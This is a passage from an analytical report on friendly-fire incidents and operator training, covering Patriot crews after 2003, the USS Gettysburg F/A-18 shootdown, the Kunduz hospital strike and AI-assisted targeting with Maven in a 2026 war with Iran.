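His other point, that the crews did what the Army had trained them to do, is well supported for the Tornado. The British board also described training that taught crews to react quickly and trust the system, and the Patriot crew did both. The point is less convincing for the F/A-18, because the tactical director didn't intend to fire. Still, if the training was wrong, disciplining these crews would not have made later crews any safer.

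### Weapon Safe and the trial of deliberate practice

The most direct fix was a new control called Weapon Safe, which Hawley described in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). Turning it on changes Patriot from a veto system back into a consent system, in which operators must explicitly consent to each engagement. It has the same effect as putting the launchers on standby, without the drawbacks.

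Weapon Safe would probably have saved the F/A-18, because readying a launcher would no longer have been enough to fire it. It might not have saved the Tornado, because the Patriot crew chose to fire. The Defense Science Board wanted more operator control but accepted that defending against heavy attacks requires a largely automatic system. Commanders therefore still have to choose between modes, and crews have to be competent in both.

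The new control didn't reduce the need for training either. Hawley's team was mildly surprised that design changes kept creating new training needs by altering how crews used the system.

The team also wanted to change how crews learned. Staff at an advanced training facility had often said that crews arrived needing extensive remedial work before they could use the facility. So the researchers and the Air Defense School set up a trial with soldiers from an operational Patriot unit. They provided training equipment, new lessons and expert soldiers as instructors. They based the lessons on deliberate practice, which builds expertise through coached work on realistic problems.

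The trial was meant to show what this training would look like, how well it would work and how soldiers would respond to it. Hawley reports positive results on all three but gives no scores, and the team was evaluating its own idea. The trial is therefore good evidence that a working unit can train this way, but weak evidence of how many more errors its crews would catch.

After the trial, the Army let units acquire similar stand-alone training equipment but did little to adopt deliberate practice, which the team considered the most important part. Hawley blames old habits and a bureaucracy that resists change. Equipment is also easier to adopt because a unit can buy a simulator and have it within a budget cycle, while deliberate practice requires experienced instructors and trainees who will stay long enough to benefit.

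Hawley's team found constant turnover in Patriot units, partly because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan and partly because the Army routinely moves people between jobs. A battery that loses its best operators every couple of years has to keep teaching the basics, without the people who could have coached the newcomers.

Heavy use of the Patriot force made training harder to schedule. When the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the congressional watchdog, examined Patriot maintenance, more than half the force was deployed, stationed abroad or preparing to deploy. Shephard Media reported that the GAO urged the Army to study how long it took to overhaul returning equipment, so that units could train more.

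### Tests after the retraining

In 2005 and 2006, the Army had an early chance to see whether its crews had improved, when a unit prepared to test new Patriot software meant to correct many of the problems from Iraq. The unit completed its scheduled training events, but Hawley and Mares report that individuals and crews did not meet their performance objectives, a shortfall that would not have shown up on a certificate based on attendance.

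According to Hawley, friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that cause them, such as dropped tracks and lost network connections, were still "all-too-frequent" during the test. The Army's evaluators concluded that using the software required more of operators than the current training standard prepared them for. Hawley writes that the request to release the software mostly ignored these problems. But poor preparation also made the result harder to interpret. If the crews hadn't learned to use the new software properly, the test couldn't show how well it would have worked with crews who had.

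The Pentagon's test director, J. Michael Gilmore, reached the same conclusion about a later test. In a comment published by Armed Forces Journal in 2011, he wrote that Patriot "requires a higher level of operator expertise that exceeds the current Army training standard". A crew could therefore meet the Army's standard and still be unable to use the weapon properly. This is a more serious problem than some crews failing to meet the standard, because repeating the same course would not fix it.

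The next major software upgrade went through a user test from May 2012 to January 2013, according to DOT&E, the test director's office. *An Alternative Front End Analysis Strategy for Complex Systems* (Cobb, Brent and colleagues, 2014) found the old approach to training still in use a year later. To decide what to teach, Army analysts divided a mission into jobs, the jobs into tasks and the tasks into steps. This produces a clear list of things to practice but omits much of what connects them. For example, an operator could learn to change a launcher's status in one lesson and to select automatic mode in another, without learning what happens when somebody changes the status while automatic mode is on. In 2003, the tactical director ordered a status change with automatic mode on.

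Cobb and colleagues were also concerned about skill decay. They cited a prediction by researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses that Patriot operators would quickly lose proficiency if they didn't use their skills, and that more practice might not help unless it included new and challenging situations. They proposed analyzing crew coordination and expert judgment as well as individual tasks. The Air Defense School agreed to try this approach on Patriot's air battle training.

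By 2017, the Army had made some real changes. Hawley thought the most important was its acceptance that the system is not always right. Courses covered incidents like those in Iraq and taught trainees to question the computer's classifications. The Army had also added checks on decisions to fire. But courses were not substantially longer, and turnover remained a problem. In tests of new software, incidents like those of 2003 still occurred, especially when events departed from the script.

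That last finding suggests that crews had learned to recognize the errors of 2003 better than errors in general. A decade earlier, after the Defense Science Board asked for training with "unbriefed surprises", Hawley and Mares had warned that adding the surprises from Iraq would not be enough, because the next war would bring different ones.

### What crews reported in 2019

*Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* (Drzymala, Graves and colleagues, 2019) appears to be the most recent detailed study of Patriot crews' supervisory skills. The researchers interviewed 29 Patriot soldiers and asked them to rank eight problems by how much each could harm a mission. An incomplete understanding of how the system works came first, with an average score of 6.9 out of 8, and automation bias came second to last, with 3.0.

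Many soldiers believed the Army had dealt with automation bias by constantly stressing the consequences of a wrong decision to fire. The retraining may have worked, but crews may also have been overconfident, since the warrant officers who specialized in the system worried about automation bias more than the others did. The groups were too small for a reliable comparison, and interviews show only how soldiers think they perform. Laboratory experiments can measure automation bias more directly.

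The two rankings may also be related. Drzymala and colleagues argue that operators can over-rely on a computer because they lack the knowledge to recognize its mistakes. A soldier might intend to question every label and still accept a false one because nothing about it seems odd. If so, warning operators against trusting the machine too much will do little good unless they also understand much better how it works.

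Soldiers reported learning much of this by themselves, often on deployments, when they had time with the equipment. They said certification was only a start, and that interpreting what the system was doing in difficult conditions took much more training. The operators in the study averaged 2.9 years' experience with Patriot, compared with 13 years for the trainers. Operators on deployment typically worked for 12 to 24 hours at a time, but long watches were hard to practice at home, and they had rarely monitored the system for long periods before deploying.

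Among other changes, Drzymala and colleagues recommended teaching operators why the system behaves as it does and creating standard measures of supervisory skill. Evaluations often recorded outcomes, such as whether the crew had avoided hitting a friendly aircraft. A crew can avoid this by luck or because the computer was right, so evaluators can't tell from the result alone whether anyone was supervising.

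### The new command system

The Army has since been connecting Patriot to the Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS), a network that lets operators use radars and launchers from different air defense systems together. It could correct one of the worst problems of 2003 by giving an isolated crew a much wider view of the airspace. The Tornado's crew might have lived if the battery that shot them down had had that view.

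But a wider picture gives operators more to follow. Before the Army fielded IBCS, Cobb and colleagues warned that combining so many sensors and weapons could overwhelm the people making decisions. They also expected a long transition in which soldiers would work with old and new equipment side by side.

Defense Daily's *Army Completes Final Assessment During IOT&E For Northrop Grumman’s IBCS* reports that IBCS completed a 10-month initial operational test, the last major test before full-rate production. Northrop Grumman, which makes the system, said the test showed that IBCS helps soldiers make faster and better-informed decisions. A manufacturer's statement is weak evidence of this, and faster decisions would not have helped in 2003, when at least one crew needed to wait.

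The Army is also adding a new radar that works with Patriot's interceptors and shares information through IBCS. In its report for fiscal 2025, DOT&E wrote that the Army planned more operational testing of the radar in fiscal 2026. DOT&E intended to follow the testing with a classified report to inform the delivery of systems to Guam. Any findings in that report about how well the crews performed won't be available to the public.

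The test office has also lost staff. In June 2026, the GAO found that cuts since May 2025 had limited the "depth and breadth" of the office's oversight, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Gilmore's finding about Patriot crews came from this office, and a smaller staff will have less time to check whether the Army's training standard is now adequate.

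## The USS Gettysburg in 2024: a cruiser crew in sustained combat

In December 2024, the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook two US Navy F/A-18s for missiles, shot one down and narrowly missed the other. The two aviators in the lost jet ejected and survived. The equipment that should have marked returning jets as friendly was failing, and the operators on duty didn't know it. In the Patriot shootdowns, by contrast, a computer had labeled friendly jets as missiles and the operators accepted the label.

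The Navy released its investigation of the shootdown a year later, along with reports on a collision and the loss of two more jets during the same deployment. Investigators concluded that the shootdown was preventable, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh, who oversaw the Gettysburg investigation, led a different carrier strike group (a carrier and its escort ships). The Navy redacted much of the 152-page report, including who was punished and how.

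### The night of December 21

The Gettysburg was escorting the carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The Houthis, an Iranian-backed armed group in Yemen, had tried to attack Navy forces there more than 200 times since October 2023. The Truman had been in the area for about a week and the Gettysburg only since December 18. The cruiser ran the strike group's air defense with Aegis, the combat system the Vincennes had used.

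The strike group launched its first strikes on the Houthis around 5 p.m. on December 21, according to a Marine Corps Times timeline that uses Universal Time, three hours behind local time. The air and missile defense commander hadn't fully approved the air wing's air defense briefing, which didn't reach every unit. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the Gettysburg took no part in planning the mission. Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, was down from about 6 p.m. until just after 9.

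The Houthis struck back sooner than the crew expected. Commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. This surprised Captain Justin Hodges, the Gettysburg's commanding officer, and he called his superiors to voice concern. TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)* reports that the strike group shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones that night, so the crew had good reason to look for more missiles.

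Several things then went wrong as the jets came home:

- Some radio messages went unacknowledged, and people on the cruiser thought all the friendly aircraft had landed.
- The cruiser's own helicopter was landing, so the crew had to reduce the main radar's coverage until shortly before the shots.
- The E-2D Hawkeye, the radar plane overhead, had trouble with its radar.
- The shift changed in the combat information center, and the new operators didn't know that identification friend or foe (IFF) was malfunctioning, as The Washington Times (2025) reported.

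The two jets appeared on the new operators' screens as unknown aircraft, and the ship's crew then mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles. Hodges decided to fire, and at 11:25 p.m. the Gettysburg launched a missile at an F/A-18 that had been refueling other jets. The jet's crew first thought the missile was chasing a drone, then saw it turn toward them and ejected just before it hit.

The cruiser fired at a second jet 92 seconds later, according to WHRO's *Navy finds USS Truman’s stint in Red Sea was marred by preventable* (2025). That pilot lit the afterburners and prepared to eject, but held off after seeing the missile's motor burn out. The missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the jet and fell into the sea. Associated Press' *Takeaways from the Navy's investigations into 4 mishaps during Houthi campaign* reported that the ship stopped the missile shortly before impact, an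 account that doesn't fit well with what the aviators saw. The crew nearly fired at a third jet before someone on the ship yelled "abort."

### Five minutes without a cease-fire order

At 11:25, the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly tracks where others had identified a cruise missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The Navy has a code word for possible friendly fire, "Bittersweet," but for almost five minutes the battle watch captain, who monitors the fight for the admiral, gave no order to cease fire or break off.

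An order at that point would have come too late for the first jet, but it might have prevented the second launch. Investigators found that the admiral commanding the strike group should have stopped that shot, Task & Purpose reports. But an order might not have been enough, since TWZ writes that people ignored or didn't hear calls to cease fire.

Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, writes in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* that the admiral exercises "command by negation." The officer running air defense acts on his own authority unless the admiral or the battle watch captain overrules him. The strike group was therefore using a veto system made up of people. The cruiser's captain had to consent before missiles were fired, but the engagement then went ahead unless somebody on the carrier objected.

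### A certified crew out of practice

The Gettysburg was certified to deploy. A senior Navy official said that fleet commanders certify only units that are "manned, trained and equipped" for the mission, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025). Yet about three months into the deployment, investigators found that operators on the cruiser and across the strike group were not proficient enough.

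One reason was that the ships had spent little time together. The Gettysburg worked with its strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the shooting. Over the deployment, the cruiser and the carrier spent nearly 60 percent of their time at sea apart. A cruiser's air defense team needs to know how the carrier's jets return, who controls them at each stage and which might be late. The team can rehearse a missile attack on its own, but it can't learn an air wing's habits from hundreds of miles away.

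Joint training before the deployment had been rushed too. The strike group got fewer opportunities than it expected, and investigators found that this made it harder for the Gettysburg and the air wing to work together. One strike group official told them that the staff had wanted more than two days for a group sail, a practice voyage with all the ships. The staff had no time to find out that a method didn't work and try another, so they marked each item as done and moved on. Army researchers had criticized Patriot training for much the same thing.

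It isn't clear whether the team lost its skill at sea or never had enough of it. Skills can fade within weeks without practice, but the ships' time apart doesn't prove this happened here. If the skill faded, the remedy is regular practice during deployment, but if the team never had enough, the Navy needs a harder test before ships leave.

Eyer believes the test was too easy. He writes that the Gettysburg completed all the required training but performed at a level the Navy would have failed in the 2000s. In his view, the Navy certified it anyway because it had too few cruisers to send another. Eyer relied on unnamed sources and published months before the investigation came out, so his account is weaker evidence than the official findings. The strike group official's complaint about rushed training supports part of his account. To settle the question, the Navy would need to compare the team's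 scores from before deployment with the same team's scores from December.

Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who signed off on the investigation, accepted some of the blame, writing that he had failed to assess the total risk in the strike group from the state of its equipment and its crews' proficiency in combat conditions. He thought an accurate assessment would have led to more questions and better support. The US directive on autonomous weapons wouldn't have required that assessment. It requires services to certify operators, but not to test a team again when a ship rejoins its group after weeks away and takes charge of air defense.

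### What better training could have changed

Investigators concluded that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown, though no one person necessarily had all the information. People on the carrier could know that jets were still coming in to land while people on the cruiser believed the last one had landed. The crew's main failure was therefore poor teamwork, which training can improve.

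The handover between shifts looks like the easiest thing to fix. Several operators told investigators that the ship's IFF often failed. The display sometimes kept showing old IFF data or didn't show replies to Mode 5, the encrypted military query. This was well known on the ship, but not to the new operators who took over that night. A rule that operators must be told which sensors are broken before they take a console, along with regular practice in following it, might have been enough to fix this.

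The Gettysburg's operators treated the missing IFF reply as evidence of a missile, but they would have had reason to discount it if they had known the IFF was broken. Suppose a working IFF gets a reply from 95 of every 100 friendly jets (an invented figure). A missile never replies, so a missing reply is 20 times as likely with a missile as with a friendly jet, and an operator is right to treat it as a warning. If the IFF isn't working at all, a missing reply is equally likely with both, and the operator learns nothing from it.

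Investigators blamed the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology, which in one sense was automation bias. According to Marine Corps Times, the investigators attributed the error partly to "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were functioning. A general lesson about not trusting machines would have done little for operators who believed this, and they had a greater need to know which systems were broken that night.

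The harder problem was getting people to challenge the captain. In what the Navy calls "forceful backup," a sailor who sees a superior making a mistake speaks up and persists until somebody responds. Investigators found that the captain had poor situation awareness and that his team couldn't help him regain it. They also found that the people on watch had failed to use forceful backup even though they were "trained on, and certified" in it. The course already covered the subject, so the Navy can't fix this simply by adding it.

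If Eyer's sources are right, several people had the answer:

- An operator on the cruiser got a valid Mode 5 reply from one of the jets before the crew reduced the radar's coverage for the helicopter. When the radar picked the jet up again, the crew misidentified it as a missile.
- Another operator recognized the jet from its radar emissions, but apparently reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking. The report got stuck in the computer.
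- Someone on the carrier announced over the air defense radio circuit that the jet was friendly, but not insistently enough to get through the noise.

The official findings broadly fit this account. Investigators wrote that "multiple data points" should have shown that the jets were friendly, as The Washington Times reported, and that crew members missed warning signs or didn't voice their concerns. But Eyer doesn't name the people who gave him the details or state their positions.

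The shout of "abort" is the best evidence that forceful backup can work, since it apparently kept the ship from firing on a third jet. But it came only after two launches, and perhaps after others had begun to doubt the targets. Speaking up is much harder before the first shot, when the captain and everyone nearby believe a missile is on its way and hesitating could cost lives. Training for that moment would have to put a few friendly jets among realistic missiles, break the IFF without telling the crew, and have the captain reach the wrong conclusion. Instructors could then count how often someone stops him.

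Drills are a simpler remedy for the battle watch captain's delay. They are a poor way to teach judgment in an air battle, but they suit a response that should be the same every time. An officer who hears "Stop shooting at us" should order a cease-fire first and sort out the details afterward. During an attack, a cease-fire might let a real missile through. Commanders could reduce that risk by having crews practice stopping one engagement without stopping the others.

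### Faults that training couldn't fix

Even a well-drilled crew would have had faulty equipment. The Link 16 network had been getting worse for weeks, and the ship had lost it repeatedly in the days and hours before the shooting. It was apparently back more than two hours before the first launch, but investigators still listed a problem with the messages through which aircraft report their position and identity. The IFF fault wasn't limited to the Gettysburg. A Navy officer told reporters that it was "across the board" and that the service had been working with contractors to fix the software.

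According to Eyer, Aegis automatically sends a Mode 5 query before a launch and won't let the ship fire if it receives a valid reply. If he is right, working IFF on the ship and the jets would have prevented both launches, whatever the captain believed. The British board reached a similar conclusion about the Tornado shot down in 2003. This kind of block protects an aircraft even when a tired or frightened crew makes a mistake, but it failed along with the IFF it depended on.

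Eyer also alleges that the ship received rushed software with faults that nobody had disclosed to the crew, and that IFF replies, aircraft position messages and electronic warfare reports sometimes got stuck in it. The Navy has since acknowledged the IFF software problem, and the investigation mentions the position messages. The claim that engineers knew how serious the faults were before they delivered the software rests on Eyer's account. If they did know, this was the same problem that Hawley's team had found with Patriot, where testers knew of errors that operators were never told about.

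Investigators found that information about other failing systems wasn't properly passed up the chain of command. Eyer adds that the Cooperative Engagement Capability, which combines radar data from several ships and aircraft, was out of service and that no one on the ship had reported the outage. He thinks the system would have identified the jet independently.

Training technicians and supervisors to report faults better might have helped. But more practice at the consoles couldn't have taught the operators about a failure that nobody had mentioned. Reporting also achieves little unless someone acts on it, and the strike group had left the IFF failures largely unaddressed.

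Other causes were command decisions that crew training couldn't have corrected. Senior officers sent the cruiser away from its group for most of the six weeks before the shooting, and had it run air defense on a night of strikes that its crew hadn't helped plan.

Investigators placed most of the blame on Hodges, the captain, calling his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent." They judged the decision against all the information available to him, while accepting that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had constrained him. The Navy had judged the captain of the Vincennes less harshly. Hodges left the ship in January 2025, after what The Washington Times described as a standard two-year tour. It is unclear from the public report whether the Navy removed him for cause.

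Better training could probably have prevented this shootdown, because so many people had a chance to stop it. Repairing the IFF seems like the more reliable fix, since it would have worked even if none of them had spoken up.

### Whether the crew was tired

The evidence that exhaustion caused the shootdown is thin, although news coverage of the four Truman reports can give that impression. WHRO lists fatigue as a factor and reports that some of the people on watch had been on duty for more than nine hours. According to Task & Purpose, investigators wrote that "physiological and psychological factors" may have reduced the crew's ability to understand what was happening. Those factors could include fatigue, but also stress and expectation.

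The Navy's summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), doesn't mention fatigue in the Gettysburg case. It lists too little joint training, a lack of forceful backup and poor cohesion across the strike group as causes. The clearest finding on fatigue is in a different report, on a jet that the Truman lost in May 2025 when an arresting cable failed. Investigators wrote that fatigue had contributed to "the crew cutting corners on maintenance."

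The case is also poor evidence about how a long campaign affects operators, because the Gettysburg fired at the jets within hours of the group's first strikes. By May, the Truman's crew had been through months of attacks, further mishaps and extensions to the deployment.

Nine hours is still a long time to watch a radar screen. Anyone who had been on duty that long when the missiles launched had started before the strikes began. Others had just arrived with the change of shift, so the room may have held both tired people and people who hadn't yet caught up. Shorter watches would have reduced fatigue but required more handovers, and the warning about the IFF got lost during a handover.

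After two destroyer collisions killed 17 sailors in 2017, the Navy tried to deal with fatigue by tightening its rules on training and rest. John Cordle, a retired captain who worked on those standards, told WHRO that the surface, submarine and carrier forces still handle fatigue differently. The Navy also had 18,000 unfilled positions at sea when it released the reports, and captains who are short of people can't easily shorten watches, whatever the rules require.

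### The Navy's response

The Navy announced 15 training initiatives, led by its center for surface and mine warfare, and said it had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown on fixing faults in Aegis. It also set up an Office of Warfighting Advantage, whose job includes incorporating lessons from mishaps into future training. Hakimzadeh recommended sending the report to dozens of units. Officials said discipline after the mishaps could include revoking a sailor's watch qualification and making them earn it again, according to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*.

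This response covers both halves of the problem, but the officials who announced it offered no evidence that it had worked. The number of initiatives and the $55 million reflect the Navy's effort but don't measure how well crews perform. A senior official told reporters that he couldn't be fully confident the Navy had addressed everything that might happen. A more useful measure would be the share of exercises in which a cruiser's crew, with the ship's IFF secretly switched off, holds fire on a returning jet and still shoots down the missiles around it. The Navy could run the same exercise before deployment and after two months at sea, which would also show how quickly a team loses proficiency.

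### Friendly fire in the Iran war

US forces have since lost more jets to friendly fire in the war with Iran. Associated Press reporter Toropin (2026) writes in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* that Kuwaiti air defenses shot down three US F-15Es in March 2026. The US directive doesn't apply to Kuwaiti crews, so Kuwait was responsible for their training. Judging whether training played a part would require an account of what those crews saw and how they had learned to respond to it.

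On December 4, 2026, an American F-16 went down near the coast of Oman after several Iranian drone and missile launches toward ships and US forces in the area. According to US Central Command's preliminary assessment, the pilot ejected "due to incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (quoted in Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). The pilot survived in good condition. An unnamed US official told Toropin that American forces had fired on the jet, but it was unclear whether they had hit it directly.

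Pitas and Lang (2026) noted in *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz* that the December 6 statement was the military's first public explanation. That day, the Pentagon also announced that it would stop using "friendly fire" and call such events "incorrect targeting." Its full investigation of the F-16 was still under way, and no completed investigation of the Kuwaiti shootdowns appears to be public.

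## Targeting at high tempo: the Kunduz hospital in 2015 and the Iran war in 2026

People who attack buildings usually have longer to decide than a missile crew does, because buildings don't move, but they can still hit the wrong one. On October 3, 2015, a US gunship fired at a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for about half an hour because its crew mistook the hospital for a building that insurgents had occupied. People picked the target without help from AI, and the gunship wasn't an autonomous weapon. In the 2026 war with Iran, the US military used AI software to find and sort targets much faster, and US forces appear to have hit a school on the first day.

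### The strike in Kunduz

The Taliban took most of Kunduz in late September 2015. On September 29, Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders) sent the coordinates of its trauma center to several US and NATO offices, and the US military entered them correctly in its no-strike list. US special operations forces went into the city with Afghan troops and stayed longer than planned. By the early hours of October 3, they had been fighting for nearly five days and nights.

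The Afghan troops planned to clear a former headquarters of the National Directorate of Security (NDS), Afghanistan's intelligence agency. The US commander on the ground agreed to have an aircraft ready to help. General John Campbell, who then led US forces in Afghanistan, described what happened next. According to Campbell (2015), in *Statement on the Kunduz MSF Hospital Investigation*:

1. The aircraft, an AC-130 with guns that fire from its side, took off 69 minutes early to help other troops under attack. Its crew left without the normal briefing or the no-strike data. Those troops turned out not to need it, so it went to Kunduz instead.
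2. Its electronics failed in flight, and the crew could no longer send video or exchange emails and electronic messages.
3. The crew believed somebody had fired a missile at them and moved to an orbit about eight miles from the target area, where their sensors were less accurate.
4. A controller on the ground gave them the correct coordinates for the NDS building, but the aircraft's system placed these in an open field more than 300 meters away from it. The crew looked for the nearest large building and found the hospital.
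5. When the aircraft returned to its normal orbit, the same coordinates pointed to the NDS building. The crew stayed with the hospital because it roughly matched the description from the ground.
6. One minute before firing, the crew sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters at Bagram. The staff there had the no-strike list but didn't notice the match.

The gunship opened fire at 2:08 a.m. About 11 minutes later, Doctors Without Borders (MSF) began calling US officials, who didn't work out which aircraft was firing, and at what, until 2:37 or 2:38. Campbell said the gunship had already stopped by then, while US Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* credits the ground commander with halting it. Investigators found at least 30 deaths. Doctors Without Borders (2016) counted 42, including 14 of its staff.

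### The sensor operator's doubts

At least one man on the gunship, the sensor operator, questioned the choice of target. Air Force Times' *Pilots, crew of AC-130 gunship acknowledged confusion before striking Kunduz hospital* (2016) recounts the crew's conversations from the released report. The sensor operator, who watched the ground through the aircraft's camera, had first suggested the hospital because it was the only large complex he could see near the field. After the aircraft returned to its normal orbit, he told the crew that the coordinates now put his sensor directly on a different compound.

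The navigator answered "Copy" and didn't pass the doubt on. He asked ground forces for a description of the target, and they described an outer wall, several buildings and an arch-shaped gate. The crew decided this fitted the hospital better. More than 20 minutes later, they received a request to "soften" a second compound, and the navigator said he wasn't sure what that meant. They asked again but still disagreed about what counted as a target of opportunity.

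The crew had good reason to distrust the coordinates when they pointed to an empty field. That reason disappeared when the aircraft returned to its normal orbit, but the crew kept ignoring the coordinates. This resembles algorithm aversion, although the system was a navigation aid that nobody would have called AI. An operator who had learned that the system's errors were linked to distance would have known when to start trusting it again. Hawley's team wanted Patriot crews to learn this kind of situation-specific trust.

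Better teamwork might also have saved the hospital, as it might have saved the jet that the Gettysburg shot down. Somebody gave the right answer aloud, but the people around him carried on. Unlike a ship's crew facing an incoming missile, the aircrew had time to stop and ask. Nobody had reported being shot at from the building, and the crew saw no hostile activity there.

But more accurate aim wouldn't have justified the strike. The ground commander couldn't see either building, relied mainly on his Afghan partners and, in the circumstances, lacked the authority to order the attack. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Leadership Failures at Many Levels* quotes the report's finding that "it was unreasonable" for the commanders to consider either building a lawful military objective. If the sensor operator had persuaded the crew, they might have unlawfully destroyed the NDS building instead of the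 hospital.

### Fatigue and the retraining of 9,000 people

CENTCOM (2016) blamed human errors compounded by process and equipment failures, and said fatigue and high operational tempo contributed. General Joseph Votel, who presented the findings, spoke of combat fatigue among the special operations forces, according to an Associated Press story published by Talking Points Memo (*US General*, 2016). His remark would mean the soldiers who requested the strike, not necessarily the airmen who carried it out. The official summaries don't give how long anyone had slept, so it is hard to separate the effect of fatigue from that of the other problems.

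Tempo affected the aircrew more obviously. They took off in such a rush that they left without their briefing or the no-strike data, and being well rested would not have changed that.

Neither Campbell's statement nor CENTCOM's release listed poor training as a cause, but training was a large part of the response. By the end of November 2015, less than two months after the strike, more than 9,000 people in Afghanistan had completed extra training on the rules of engagement, who had authority to order what, and the commander's tactical guidance. Boards reviewed the flight certification of three of the aircrew, and another service member had to recertify in their specialty. Defense Secretary Ash Carter also ordered the services to use Kunduz as a scenario in pre-deployment training, according to PBS's *Punishments but no criminal charges in U.S. attack on hospital*.

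The extra instruction addressed one error, the ground commander's misunderstanding of what he could request. It was much less relevant to the aircrew's error, and CENTCOM gave no evidence that anyone performed better afterward. Because the instruction reached 9,000 people in a few weeks, it probably consisted more of briefings than of coached practice.

CENTCOM made another change that would probably have done more to protect the hospital. Crews now take off with the no-strike list loaded into the aircraft. On the night of the strike, according to PBS, somebody emailed the data to the gunship in flight, but it did not arrive and the sender never checked.

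### How Maven passes targets to commanders

A decade later, US forces had software to do much of the searching and sorting. The Maven Smart System, a decision-support system built by the data company Palantir, grew out of Project Maven, the Pentagon's first major AI program. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes it as combining computer vision, machine learning and data from different sources to help people identify targets.

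Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated the process in a video described by ABC 17 News. The software identifies a possible target and moves it into a "workflow", where military leaders consider how to respond. Stanley said this had previously taken eight or nine separate systems. As officials describe it, Maven is a consent system, because an attack requires somebody's approval.

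Maven also lets far fewer people do targeting work. Kahn and colleagues cite research on the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which used Maven and 20 support staff to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that needed more than 2,000. Some of the people no longer needed might have noticed that a building was a school, though most of the 2,000 presumably never checked for that.

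Kahn and colleagues write that in the war with Iran, CENTCOM reportedly used Maven to get information to senior commanders in minutes, when it had once taken hours or days. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads CENTCOM, said in a clip broadcast by Democracy Now! that AI tools could turn such processes "into seconds". These descriptions are easy to misread because they concern how fast information moves, not how long a person examines a target before approving it. No official figure for that review time appears to be public. Cooper also said that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot.

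CENTCOM said it had hit more than 5,500 targets in Iran, according to the Libertarian Institute's *Department of War Using Palantir AI to Pick Targets in Iran*. Some of those targets would have been on lists for years, and people would have suggested others, so the total doesn't show how many Maven suggested.

### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. The missiles reportedly killed between 150 and 175 people, at least 123 of them children.

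The United States very probably fired the missiles. The New York Times (2026) reported on March 11 that an ongoing military investigation had reached that preliminary conclusion. A US official and another person familiar with the targeting told The Washington Post much the same, in a story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). President Trump had at first blamed Iran, then said he wasn't certain, and later said he would accept the Pentagon's findings, according to WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165*. The Pentagon appears not to have published its findings by early December, so the evidence is what officials have told reporters.

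The New York Times reported that CENTCOM officers created the coordinates from outdated information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, and two sources told Reuters (2026) that old data may have been to blame. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been inside its perimeter. According to Air Force Times, satellite images analyzed by Amnesty International show that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016. If the target file still included the school in the base, the file was about ten years out of date. The school had its own website by then.

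The role of software is much less clear. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon on March 12 whether Maven had identified the school as a target, and there is still no public answer. Two later reports that bear on the question point to different failures.

In July, three sources told CNN that the military's target-development platform had displayed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that they said officials ignored the warnings for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike. It isn't clear whether the platform was Maven.

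In September, Bloomberg reported that officials involved in the Pentagon's review had named over-reliance on AI as a contributing factor, alongside flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, relays this in a newsletter strongly opposed to the Trump administration. The title overstates AI's role, since it was one of four factors. Both reports could be true, because a staff that had come to depend on software to process targets might also have learned to click past its warnings.

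It is therefore unknown whether an AI system proposed the school, ranked it, or only passed along a target that people had listed years earlier. It is also unknown who approved the strike, what that person saw, and how long they looked. The full report might not settle all these questions. After US strikes in Iraq in February 2024, a senior official boasted that AI had helped find the targets, but CENTCOM later said it "did not know" whether AI had been involved, according to Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’*.

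Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). In October, Bloomberg reported that the document had been nearly finished for months and that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted to hold it until after the November 3 elections (cited in Crust News, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms*, 2026). The day before the elections, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) was still suggesting what lawmakers should ask the department about AI in targeting.

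Nobody outside the military knows how it trained the people who prepared this target, so it is hard to judge whether better training would have prevented the strike. If CNN's sources are right, the screen displayed a warning that the intelligence was old, so ignorance wasn't the main problem and a course on automation bias would have added little. An analyst might have needed the authority to hold a target back when senior officers wanted to move on, and a course can't give an analyst that authority.

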